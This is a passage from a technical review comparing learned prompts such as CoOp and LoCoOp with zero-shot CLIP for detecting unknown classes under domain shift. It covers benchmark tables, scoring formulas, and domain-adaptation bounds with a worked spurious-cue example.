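CoOp's average AUROC is higher than zero-shot CLIP's only because of Textures. On the other three collections, CoOp's AUROC is level with zero-shot CLIP's or slightly below. CoOp's FPR95 is lower on all four, but leaving out Textures reduces the average improvement from 6.0 points to 1.8. LoCoOp beats zero-shot CLIP on all four collections by both measures.

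Changing the score can help about as much as training the prompt. Miyai and colleagues also tested a version of the MCM score that adds the highest class probability found in any single image region. This score lowers zero-shot CLIP's FPR95 to 35.47%, slightly below that of 16-shot CoOp with the ordinary MCM score, although CoOp still has the higher AUROC. When both methods use the new score, CoOp again does worse than zero-shot CLIP at one shot and has the lower FPR95 at 16 shots. LoCoOp does best, with an FPR95 of 28.66% at 16 shots.

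The size of the gain also varies between studies, mostly because the zero-shot baseline varies. With the ordinary MCM score, CoOp's FPR95 on ImageNet is about 36% to 38% in all three studies described so far. Zero-shot CLIP's is 42.82% in the LoCoOp experiments but 37.6% in those of Liu and colleagues, so CoOp's advantage is 6.0 points in the former and 1.5 in the latter.

### Background cues and accuracy

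At 16 shots, LoCoOp detects unknown classes better than CoOp but is 0.4 points less accurate on the known ones, or about 200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Miyai and colleagues suggest that backgrounds help with classification. An animal on grass is more likely to be a dog, so a prompt that ignores grass loses a useful clue. The same clue harms detection if it leads to a high score for a picture of grass without a dog.

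With one training image per class, LoCoOp is 0.65 points more accurate than CoOp. Miyai and colleagues explain that CoOp has too little training data in this case, while LoCoOp can also learn from the many background regions in each image.

The explanation for the loss at 16 shots is plausible but still a hypothesis. The new term competes with the classification loss, which could lower accuracy slightly even if backgrounds did not help identify the object. A more direct test would compare the two prompts on known objects photographed against unusual backgrounds.

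### Unknown classes that resemble the known ones

Unknown classes are harder to detect when they resemble the known ones, as when both are car models. Researchers often call this problem near-OOD detection. The base-to-new datasets can test it, with the base classes as known and the new classes as unknown. In the DeCoOp experiments, which used this setup, CoOp separated base from new classes less well than zero-shot CLIP did.

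On CUB, CoOp instead beats zero-shot CLIP, with a higher AUROC for 15 of the 17 scores (80.4% against 75.4% for MCM) and a better FPR95 for 16. Closely related unknown classes therefore don't always favour the hand-written prompt. The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. If the DeCoOp experiments computed their softmax score at CLIP's default temperature, their result would fit the low-temperature losses that Ming and Li found. The known classes also differ, since CUB has only birds, while the DeCoOp average covers 11 very different datasets.

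Jung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Near OOD Detection in Prompt Learning*, ran a broader comparison of learned prompts, testing eight methods on the 11 base-to-new datasets and on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each serving as the unknown set for the other. They trained with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots, using three random seeds, and averaged the results. The comparison doesn't include zero-shot CLIP, so it shows which learned prompts detect unknown classes best but not whether training improved detection.

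The task was difficult for all eight methods. With the MCM score, their average FPR95 was between 56% and 64%. With the highest cosine, average AUROC ranged from 77.55% for LoCoOp to 83.85% for PromptSRC, a method that keeps its prompts close to the original CLIP.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. With the highest cosine similarity as the score, CoOp's AUROC was 93.78% on ImageNet but only 55.99% on aircraft, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The ImageNet split is probably easy because the class list begins with animals, so most of the known classes are animals and most of the unknown ones are objects. Known and unknown classes from the same dataset aren't necessarily similar.

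LoCoOp's last place is surprising for a method designed for detection. It may have more to do with the score than with the similarity of the classes, as these AUROC values for CoOp and LoCoOp suggest. The first row comes from Jung and colleagues and the other two from Liu and colleagues:

| Known classes | CoOp, highest cosine | LoCoOp, highest cosine | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
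| 13 datasets | 80.74 | 77.55 | 79.41 | 79.22 |
| CUB | 81.9 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet | 84.8 | 79.8 | 91.9 | 92.7 |

When the highest cosine is used as the score, LoCoOp trails CoOp by 3 to 5 points in every row, including on ImageNet, where the unknown images are very different from the known ones. With the MCM score, the two methods perform nearly the same when the known and unknown classes are similar, and LoCoOp leads on ImageNet. Similar classes seem to remove LoCoOp's advantage, and using the highest cosine instead of MCM puts it clearly behind CoOp.

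A correction that Jung and colleagues propose helps explain this. They run the learned context vectors through the text encoder without any class name and compute the cosine $s_\varnothing$ between the result and the image. This measures how well the image fits the context alone, whatever the class. They then subtract a multiple of it from the highest cosine:

$$S(x) = \max_i s_i - \beta s_\varnothing, \qquad \beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_\varnothing, \max_i s_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(s_\varnothing)}$$

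They estimate $\beta$ from the known-class training images, so the correction needs no images from unknown classes and no retraining. It raised LoCoOp's average AUROC by 4.18 points, to 81.74%, but CoOp's by only 1.09, to 81.84%. Most of LoCoOp's deficit therefore came from a part of the cosine that is unrelated to any particular class. The MCM score makes a similar correction by comparing the best match with the average one.

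### Fine-tuning more than the prompt

Full fine-tuning changes CLIP's weights, so it could affect detection more than prompt learning does. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 32 whose image encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy, but some fine-tuned models detected unknown classes worse than zero-shot models did. Models fine-tuned on the larger ImageNet-12K before ImageNet generally detected unknown classes better than those fine-tuned on ImageNet alone, although they were no more accurate.

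Tu and colleagues used the MCM score for the zero-shot models and the largest softmax probability for the fine-tuned ones, so some of the difference between them may come from the score. The choice of score can't explain why fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K helped, since they used the same score for both groups of fine-tuned models.

The LoCoOp experiments include a smaller comparison with four methods that fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet training set. These models were over 79% accurate, compared with 67% for zero-shot CLIP, but two had clearly worse FPR95, at 47.75% and 50.20%. A third had about the same FPR95 as zero-shot CLIP. The fourth had a published FPR95 of 37.93%, but when Miyai and colleagues reran it, they got 42.20%, also about the same as zero-shot CLIP.

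Long training can also cause harm. Zang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization*, found that long fine-tuning without suitable regularisation made CLIP overfit the known classes and do worse on unknown ones. However, their main tests supply the names of the unknown classes and measure accuracy, so they provide little direct evidence about detection. In the LoCoOp experiments, training CoOp for 70 passes over the images instead of 50 did not change the results, but that increase is too small to rule out harm from much longer training.

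Hand-written prompts have a similar trade-off between accuracy and detection. When Tu and colleagues replaced the usual 80 templates with five, accuracy generally fell, but detection improved when the unknown images came from SUN. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), an extended version of the study, also reports that prompts written by language models improve accuracy but may not improve detection. The most accurate zero-shot baseline may therefore not be the best at detection.

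## Tests that combine domain shift with unknown classes

In practice, a model may encounter known classes in a new domain alongside unknown classes. *Full-spectrum OOD detection* tests both. It adds known-class images from other domains to the test set, and the model should accept these images while rejecting unknown classes. For example, it should accept a cartoon of a known dog breed but reject a photograph of an unknown breed.

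Many of these tests measure both accuracy and detection of unknown classes, so they can show whether a learned prompt does worse than zero-shot CLIP on one or both. But few repeat the comparison without the domain shift.

### Splitting ImageNet into known and unknown classes

Noda and colleagues first built a benchmark without domain shift, ImageNet-X, and then added shifted images to make ImageNet-FS-X:

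1. Group ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.
2. Divide each parent's classes between a known and an unknown side, so that each side has 500 classes with close relatives on the other. Dalmatians are known, for example, and Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, are unknown.
3. Add images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. Divide them by the same list of classes.

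Because of step 3, the unknown classes change style along with the known ones. Earlier full-spectrum tests changed the style of only the known images, which made it hard to separate the effects of style and class.

Noda and colleagues trained CoOp and LoCoOp with 16 shots and averaged three runs. These are the AUROC values, including those for two further datasets, iWildCam and FMoW:

| Prompt and score | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
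|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 74.32 | 68.83 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| CoOp, MCM | 76.63 | 69.41 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
| Zero-shot, MCM plus image regions | 75.36 | 70.79 | 72.46 | 52.85 |
| LoCoOp, MCM plus image regions | 73.74 | 68.40 | 65.50 | 55.99 |

CoOp loses 7.22 points under the domain shift on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP loses 5.49. CoOp stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 2.31 points to 0.58.

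Even that small lead seems to come from the unshifted images. Ordinary ImageNet photographs make up half of the images on each side, so a quarter of the known-unknown pairs behind the AUROC contain no shifted image, and for those pairs the AUROC is the ImageNet-X value. Taking them out leaves 67.0% for CoOp and 67.0% for zero-shot CLIP. This calculation assumes that the test pools all the images, as the description implies. (The description has at least one mistake, since it lists 987 classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200.)

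Noda and colleagues conclude that training on a few images biases a method towards the look of those images, because AUROC drops more for the trained methods. The difference is small on average, with the four trained methods losing 5.9 points and the five zero-shot methods 5.3. A zero-shot method with extra prompts for absent classes has the largest single loss, 7.27 points. Comparisons between methods that use the same score support the conclusion better. CoOp loses 1.7 points more than zero-shot CLIP when both use the MCM score, and LoCoOp loses 0.8 points more than zero-shot CLIP when both use the score that includes image regions. However, LoCoOp was already behind zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-X, so the shift only widened the gap.

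### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

The other two datasets contain shifts that arise in real use. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the shift is a change of camera location. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, and the shift is a change of year. Noda and colleagues randomly chose half of each dataset's classes as the known ones, which gave 91 animals in iWildCam and 31 types of facility in FMoW.

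They report accuracy on the known classes separately for familiar and new conditions:

| Known-class images | Zero-shot accuracy | CoOp accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar locations | 7.63 | 40.79 | +33.16 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 14.68 | 41.44 | +26.76 |
| FMoW, familiar years | 20.14 | 37.97 | +17.83 |
| FMoW, new years | 22.56 | 39.53 | +16.97 |

On iWildCam, CoOp almost triples accuracy in new locations, but its AUROC is 5.07 points below zero-shot CLIP's. The learned prompt makes CLIP much better at classifying known animals but worse at detecting images that contain none of them. LoCoOp gains even more accuracy than CoOp, but its AUROC is 6.96 points below zero-shot CLIP's with the same score.

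Noda and colleagues give one AUROC for familiar and new locations together, so CoOp might do just as badly without a change of location. Images from new locations must contribute to CoOp's 5.07-point loss relative to zero-shot CLIP, because only 2.8% of the known-unknown pairs have both images from familiar locations. Even if zero-shot CLIP ranked all of those pairs correctly and CoOp ranked them all wrongly, they would explain only 2.8 points of the loss. But this doesn't show that the change of location caused the loss.

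The other limit is that the unknown classes include "empty", the dataset's label for photographs without an animal. Rejecting an empty photograph is a different task from rejecting an unfamiliar species, and zero-shot CLIP may be able to do it even if it can't tell two known species apart. The empty photographs may be why there are nearly twice as many unknown-class as known-class images from new locations. Computing AUROC without them would show whether CoOp is also worse at detecting unknown animals.

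On FMoW, CoOp improves both accuracy and detection of unknown classes, but its AUROC is still only 56.44%. Zero-shot CLIP's hand-written prompt scores 52.80%, barely better than guessing, so there was little detection ability for CoOp to reduce.

*COOkeD* (2025), which proposes combining zero-shot CLIP with trained classifiers, argues that most detection studies stay in CLIP's "comfort zone" of everyday objects that it already classifies well, and that training is often necessary outside it. On iWildCam, training does improve accuracy, but zero-shot CLIP is better at detecting unknown classes, even though it identifies fewer than one in six animals correctly. Hand-written prompts don't guarantee good detection, however. Two of the zero-shot methods that add prompts for unknown classes have an AUROC of about 62% on iWildCam, well below CoOp's.

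### When only the known classes change style

*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses two full-spectrum benchmarks, one with 200 known classes and the other with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In both, the known classes appear in ordinary photographs and in images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, and the unknown classes come from separate datasets.

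They call SSB-hard and NINCO, two datasets with unknown classes, "near", and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O "far". The accuracy figures cover both ordinary and shifted images of the known classes. The results with ViT-B/16 were:

| Known classes | Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Zero-shot | 76.37 | 70.07 | 88.99 | 87.24 | 62.43 |
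| | CoOp | 73.41 | 63.69 | 85.75 | 91.84 | 67.60 |
| | CoCoOp | 74.32 | 67.17 | 88.42 | 89.07 | 70.29 |
| | LoCoOp | 75.33 | 70.15 | 89.10 | 81.18 | 49.82 |
| | LSA | 76.54 | 85.41 | 90.97 | 52.73 | 32.41 |
| 1,000 | Zero-shot | 58.52 | 58.11 | 82.56 | 94.74 | 77.47 |
| | CoOp | 61.22 | 56.36 | 82.41 | 95.82 | 80.31 |
| | CoCoOp | 60.95 | 53.11 | 74.48 | 96.23 | 79.59 |
| | LoCoOp | 59.83 | 59.34 | 84.02 | 90.91 | 54.33 |
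| | LSA | 61.74 | 78.22 | 86.85 | 70.56 | 48.06 |

With 200 known classes, CoOp and CoCoOp do worse than zero-shot CLIP on all five measures. With 1,000 known classes, both gain more than two points of accuracy but do worse on all four detection measures.

The loss of accuracy with 200 classes is surprising because CoOp was more accurate than the single hand-written prompt on every variant in the earlier ImageNet tests with the same encoder. Those tests did not include the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, which may partly explain the difference. Lu and colleagues combine ordinary and shifted images in one accuracy figure, so CoOp may have been less accurate on the ordinary photographs too.

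With 200 classes, LoCoOp roughly matches zero-shot CLIP on AUROC when the score includes image regions, as in the table. With the MCM score, its AUROC falls to 65.28% on the near datasets and 86.12% on the far ones, both below zero-shot CLIP. Lu and colleagues write the MCM score as the highest cosine similarity, without a softmax, so their values may not be comparable with those from other studies.

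### The same unknown classes without the shift

Noda and colleagues tested CoOp against the same five datasets of unknown classes, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known images. Together, the two studies come close to a comparison of detection with and without domain shift. These are the AUROC values with 1,000 known classes:

| Unknown classes | Known images | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoOp minus zero-shot |
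|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard, NINCO | Ordinary | 63.72 | 67.54 | +3.82 |
| SSB-hard, NINCO | Ordinary and shifted | 58.11 | 56.36 | −1.75 |
| iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Ordinary | 90.52 | 92.38 | +1.86 |
| iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Ordinary and shifted | 82.56 | 82.41 | −0.15 |

CoOp does better than zero-shot CLIP on both groups of unknown classes when the known images are ordinary, but worse on both when some of them are shifted. A learned prompt would produce this pattern if it gave lower scores to known classes in an unfamiliar style. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies trained separate prompts and may have used different scores. Noda and colleagues also treated each group as one large dataset, while Lu and colleagues averaged the results for the separate datasets.

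On ImageNet-FS-X, where the unknown classes change style too, CoOp did not fall behind zero-shot CLIP. This matches a situation where a system moves entirely from photographs to drawings, so the unknown classes are also drawings. CoOp seems to do worse under the other design, where a system receives drawings of known classes mixed with photographs of unknown ones and should not treat a drawing as unknown merely because it is a drawing.

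### Detection with negative prompts

Lu and colleagues' own method, Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment (LSA), does better than zero-shot CLIP on every measure in the table, so learned prompts don't have to lose on these benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to CLIP's image vectors for each known class.
2. Draw random vectors from each distribution. Keep the most probable one as an extra example of the class and the least probable one as a stand-in for an unknown class.
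3. Train prompts for the known classes, together with "negative" prompts that match the stand-ins.
4. Score each test image by how much better it matches the known-class prompts than the negative ones.

With $s_k$ for the cosines with the $K$ known-class texts and $\tilde{s}_m$ for those with the $M$ negative texts, the score is

$$S(x) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k} - \log\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_m}$$

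The comparison with CoOp favours LSA in two ways. LSA trains directly on 16 images per class, but uses another 500 per class to estimate the distributions. It also adds another score when the unknown classes are near ones, although a user would not know in advance whether they are. Without that score, its AUROC on the near datasets with 200 known classes is 82.35%, still 12 points above zero-shot CLIP.

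### New classes in the new domain

Abdar, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Catching the Unknown with Limited Data*, made the test harder by changing the classes as well. Their source domain has many labelled images. The target domain has different classes and only a few labelled images of each. The model must sort new target images into the target classes and reject images that belong to none of them. These results use ViT-B/32, with the highest logit as the detection score:

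| Source and target | Measure | Zero-shot | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs to clip art | Accuracy | 75.29 | 70.34 | 73.50 |
| | AUROC | 78.63 | 74.29 | 77.00 |
| DomainNet, clip art to paintings | Accuracy | 77.15 | 79.10 | 80.27 |
| | AUROC | 81.44 | 80.74 | 78.82 |
| DomainNet, real photographs to clip art | Accuracy | 84.92 | 86.27 | 86.94 |
| | AUROC | 85.54 | 85.78 | 85.21 |
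| DomainNet, real photographs to paintings | Accuracy | 81.45 | 83.56 | 83.66 |
| | AUROC | 83.80 | 83.97 | 80.10 |
| Mini-ImageNet (everyday objects) to CUB (birds) | Accuracy | 60.61 | 68.70 | 62.68 |
| | AUROC | 72.00 | 70.88 | 69.22 |

On Office-Home, CoOp loses 4.95 points of accuracy and 4.34 points of AUROC. CoCoOp loses less on both measures. Abdar and colleagues report uncertainties of at most 0.41 points for these results, so the losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

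CoOp has lower accuracy than zero-shot CLIP in one of the five settings and lower AUROC in three. CoCoOp has lower accuracy in one and lower AUROC in all five. Abdar and colleagues write that all the prompt learning methods are more accurate than zero-shot CLIP. This is true of the averages over the five settings, but on Office-Home four of the six methods they compare are less accurate.

On Office-Home, the prompts had to transfer to new classes as well as a new style, so the loss cannot be attributed to the change of style alone. CoOp lost 11 points on average in the base-to-new test even though the style stayed the same. A few labelled target images should make the transfer easier, but the experiment does not separate the effects of class, style and number of images. Moving from real photographs to clip art on DomainNet involves much the same change of style as on Office-Home, but CoOp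 gains slightly there on both measures.

Abdar and colleagues also varied the prompt length in their own method, which learns linked vectors for the image and text encoders. Longer prompts hardly changed accuracy but consistently gave slightly lower AUROC. Abdar and colleagues suggest that there are too few target images to fit more vectors well. In the ImageNet tests, longer CoOp prompts were less accurate under domain shift, so shorter prompts look like the safer choice in both cases. Abdar and colleagues did not vary the prompt length for CoOp, so it is unclear whether length affects its detection of unknown classes in the same way.

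### Tests that reward rejecting a new domain

Some studies treat images of a known class from a new domain as inputs to reject. A better score on these tests can mean that the prompt is *more* sensitive to domain shift.

In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues tested models built like CLIP but trained on medical images. Each task had two known classes, such as healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy. The models were supposed to reject three kinds of images: unknown diseases, the known classes in a different kind of image, and everyday photographs from ImageNet. For the eye model, the second kind came from a wide-field camera. For the X-ray model, they were CT scans, and for the tissue model, they showed the colon instead of the lung.

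CoOp, trained with 50 images per class, had these AUROC values compared with zero-shot MCM:

| Model | Prompt | Unknown diseases | Known classes, different images | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (eyes) | Zero-shot | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| | CoOp | 70.3 | 45.6 | 90.4 |
| UniMedCLIP (X-rays) | Zero-shot | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| | CoOp | 76.4 | 83.5 | 56.2 |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | Zero-shot | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
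| | CoOp | 67.2 | 55.6 | 66.4 |

CoOp has a higher AUROC than zero-shot CLIP in eight of nine comparisons. Its gains of 11 to 23 points on unknown diseases are much larger than those on ImageNet, partly because zero-shot detection of the diseases was hardly better than guessing. The disease gains are evidence that training can help detection in a specialised field, but the known diseases in that test do not change domain.

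For known classes in different images, whether a higher AUROC is better depends on whether the model should reject those images. For a hospital that wants to stop an X-ray model from classifying CT scans, CoOp's AUROC of 83.5% is an improvement on 75.9%. If a hospital wants the eye model to keep working with a new camera, the new images should score no lower than the old ones, which means an AUROC of 50% or less. By that standard, CoOp makes the results worse with all three models, although its AUROC stays below 50% on eye images. Ju and colleagues give no accuracy figures for CoOp, so the experiment doesn't show whether its diagnoses remain accurate in the new images.

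Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a similar design on ImageNet in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained CoOp on ordinary photographs and treated ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch as images to reject, although all three show known classes. CoOp's average AUROC was 72.35% with one shot and 73.76% with four, and it rose on each of the three sets by 1.1 to 1.8 points. With more training images, the prompt separated ordinary photographs from shifted ones more sharply, which is a drawback when the model should accept both. Liang and colleagues report no zero-shot result for this test, so we can't tell whether CoOp was more sensitive to the shift than the hand-written prompt.

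They do include zero-shot CLIP in tests with truly unknown classes and no intended domain shift. There CoOp did worse with both one and four shots:

| Known classes | Zero-shot AUROC | CoOp, 1-shot | CoOp, 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 77.15 | 74.78 | 76.17 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 90.35 | 88.66 | 87.98 |

With 1,000 known classes, the four-shot deficit comes entirely from NINCO, one of the three sets of unknown classes. With 100 known classes, CoOp trails on all three. CoOp also trailed at one shot in the LoCoOp experiments, without any domain shift.

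Liang and colleagues' own score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one:

$$S(x) = z_1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} z_j$$

Here $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the logits in descending order, and $N$ sets how many of them the score uses. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the selection procedure gave $N = 88$. LogitGap raised four-shot CoOp's AUROC on truly unknown classes to 78.41%, which is above zero-shot CLIP with MCM but below zero-shot CLIP with LogitGap (79.41%). LogitGap improved detection for both prompts, but zero-shot CLIP was better than CoOp with either score.

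### One or five images from each class

In *OSLOPROMPT* (2025), N C, Gupta and colleagues trained on several source domains with one or five images per class, then tested on an unseen domain that also contained unknown classes. This is close to an ideal test of the combined shift, but they reported no result for plain zero-shot CLIP. They also left CoOp and CoCoOp out of the main comparison, saying that these methods overfit the known classes and generally fail to detect unknown ones, but gave no figures to support this.

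One method trains an extra prompt for an "unknown" class. A language model suggests names similar to the known classes, and an image generator produces images of them in the style of each source domain. If the styles didn't match, the prompt could learn to separate known from unknown classes by style alone. Replacing these images with more loosely related ones lowered the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and unknown-class detection by 23 points on Office-Home and 18.5 on a smaller version of DomainNet.

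The results also show that accuracy and detection can move in opposite directions as training data grows:

| Dataset | Accuracy, 1-shot | Accuracy, 5-shot | Harmonic mean, 1-shot | Harmonic mean, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 69.73 | 75.33 | 64.04 | 62.08 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 69.00 | 74.52 | 67.57 | 66.58 |

On both datasets, the harmonic mean fell while accuracy rose, so performance on unknown classes must have dropped. The averages imply a drop of about six points on each, which N C and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting. On the other three datasets, accuracy and the harmonic mean both rose with more training images.

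### Federated training and the i.i.d. assumption

In federated prompt learning, several organisations, called clients, train prompts together without sharing their images. Each client fits a prompt to its own data, and a central server averages the prompts, giving more weight to clients with more images of a class. Hospitals could work this way, but their patients and scanners differ, so their images do not follow one distribution and the i.i.d. assumption fails during training as well as at test time.

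Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *FOCoOp* that existing federated methods trade performance on shifted images or detection of unknown classes for higher accuracy. Detection is harder in this setting because a class missing from one client's data may be a known class at another. Their plot of this trade-off compares federated methods with one another, so it does not establish that any of them does worse than zero-shot CLIP.

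Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CRoFT*, state an i.i.d. assumption explicitly, but only within each domain. They assume $m$ independent samples from the source domain and $m$ from the target domain, which may have different distributions. Their upper bound on the target-domain risk then includes these two terms, among others:

$$\mathrm{Div}(S,T) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v\log(m/v)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

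The first term measures the difference between the domains. The second depends on the model's complexity $v$ and the permitted probability of error $\delta$, and is the only one of the two that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Like the simpler decomposition of risk for prompts, the bound doesn't determine whether a learned prompt does worse than a hand-written one.

In these experiments, CoOp had higher accuracy and AUROC than zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 58.4% on shifted images and an AUROC of 75.6% for unknown classes. Three sets of CoOp results had accuracies of 60.5%, 61.3% and 61.5%, with AUROC values of 76.7%, 77.8% and 79.1%. CoOp was slightly worse only on FPR95 in the set with the lowest AUROC, at 78.1% compared with 77.3% for zero-shot CLIP.

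### Accuracy and detection by setting

The table shows CoOp's result minus zero-shot CLIP's, in percentage points, for the studies that compare the two and in which the model should accept known classes in the new domain. Ten settings have results for both accuracy and AUROC. CoOp scored lower than zero-shot CLIP on both measures in two of these settings, lower only on AUROC in four, and higher on both in four.

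| Study | Setting | Accuracy | AUROC | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noda and colleagues | ImageNet-FS-X | Not reported | +0.58 | Not AUROC |
| Noda and colleagues | iWildCam, new locations (AUROC includes familiar ones) | +26.76 | −5.07 | AUROC |
| Noda and colleagues | FMoW, new years (AUROC includes familiar ones) | +16.97 | +3.64 | Neither |
| Lu and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 known classes | −2.96 | −6.38 near, −3.24 far | Both |
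| Lu and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 known classes | +2.70 | −1.75 near, −0.15 far | AUROC |
| Zhu and colleagues | Shifted images and unknown classes | +2.1 to +3.1 | +1.1 to +3.5 | Neither |
| Abdar and colleagues | Office-Home, real photographs to clip art, new classes | −4.95 | −4.34 | Both |
| Abdar and colleagues | DomainNet, clip art to paintings, new classes | +1.95 | −0.70 | AUROC |
| Abdar and colleagues | DomainNet, real photographs to clip art, new classes | +1.35 | +0.24 | Neither |
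| Abdar and colleagues | DomainNet, real photographs to paintings, new classes | +2.11 | +0.17 | Neither |
| Abdar and colleagues | Everyday objects to birds, new classes | +8.09 | −1.12 | AUROC |

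## Proposed explanations and how well they are supported

Researchers usually attribute the worse performance of learned prompts to spurious cues in the training images, overfitting or overconfidence. Learning theory is consistent with each of these explanations, but it doesn't predict when a learned prompt will do worse than a hand-written one.

### What the domain adaptation bound permits

Under the i.i.d. assumption, training error is a reliable guide to test error. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give the general form of the guarantee:

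$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(h) - R(h)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the empirical risk and the true risk of a classifier $h$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

Under domain shift, the bound needs extra terms. The standard version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For binary classification, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

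$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

- $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's errors in the source and target domains.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures the distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The distance is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
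- $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the share of target images on which the two disagree. That share exceeds their disagreement on source images by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, and their disagreement on source images is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

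Unlabelled images from both domains are enough to estimate the distance, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target images. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

For prompt learning, $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier that the context vectors can produce. With four vectors, this includes the classifier for the hand-written prompt "a photo of a". The learned and hand-written prompts then have the same distance and $\lambda$, so their bounds differ only in source error. The learned prompt usually has lower source error, so its upper bound on target error is also smaller. Someone who read the bound as a prediction would expect the learned prompt to have lower target error.

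A related result is more useful for comparing two prompts. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a divergence that limits how much the difference in risk between two classifiers can change from one domain to another. If this limit is smaller than a learned prompt's lead over zero-shot CLIP in the source domain, the prompt will also lead in the target domain. With ViT-B/16, the 16-vector CoOp prompt led by 5.19 points on ImageNet, and its lead shrank by 4.63 points on sketches. With ResNet-50, it led by 4.77 points on ImageNet, but the difference changed by 5.35 points on sketches, so it did worse than zero-shot CLIP there.

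Ben-David and colleagues' bound assumes that both domains have the same two labels, so it doesn't cover new classes, where learned prompts lose the most accuracy, or the detection of unknown classes.

### A spurious cue in two features

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a class in the training images but not in general. Relying on such a cue can make a learned prompt more accurate in the source domain and less accurate in the target domain.

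Suppose CLIP has to tell ducks from chickens. In the source domain, all ducks are on water and all chickens are on grass. In the target domain, the backgrounds are swapped. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The hand-written prompt uses only the animal's shape, which always adds 0.5 to the margin. Training adds a background term, which is +0.8 when the background is the one the correct class had in the source domain and −0.8 when it isn't.

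| Domain | Background | Zero-shot margin | Learned margin | Zero-shot loss | Learned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | +1 | +0.5 | +1.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Target | −1 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Both prompts label every source image correctly, so source accuracy can't distinguish them. The learned prompt has about half the training loss because cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, even when the answer is already right. But the learned prompt gets every image in the target domain wrong. Training could have reached the same loss by giving shape 2.6 times as much weight, but the source images give no reason to prefer that solution.

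The example also shows that the domain adaptation bound can fail to distinguish a prompt that works in the target domain from one that doesn't. The two prompts never disagree in the source domain and always disagree in the target domain, so half the distance is 1. The hand-written prompt makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda$ is 0. The bound therefore allows both prompts a target error of 100%, but only the learned prompt has that error.

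Relying on a spurious cue doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose shape points to the wrong class in 20% of images, giving −0.5 instead of +0.5. The hand-written prompt then has 80% accuracy. The learned prompt's predictions always match the background, because the background's 0.8 outweighs shape's 0.5, so its accuracy equals the share of images whose background fits the class. It beats the hand-written prompt whenever that share is above 80%. If training had given the background a weight below 0.5, the background would never have changed the prediction, and the two prompts would have been equally accurate.

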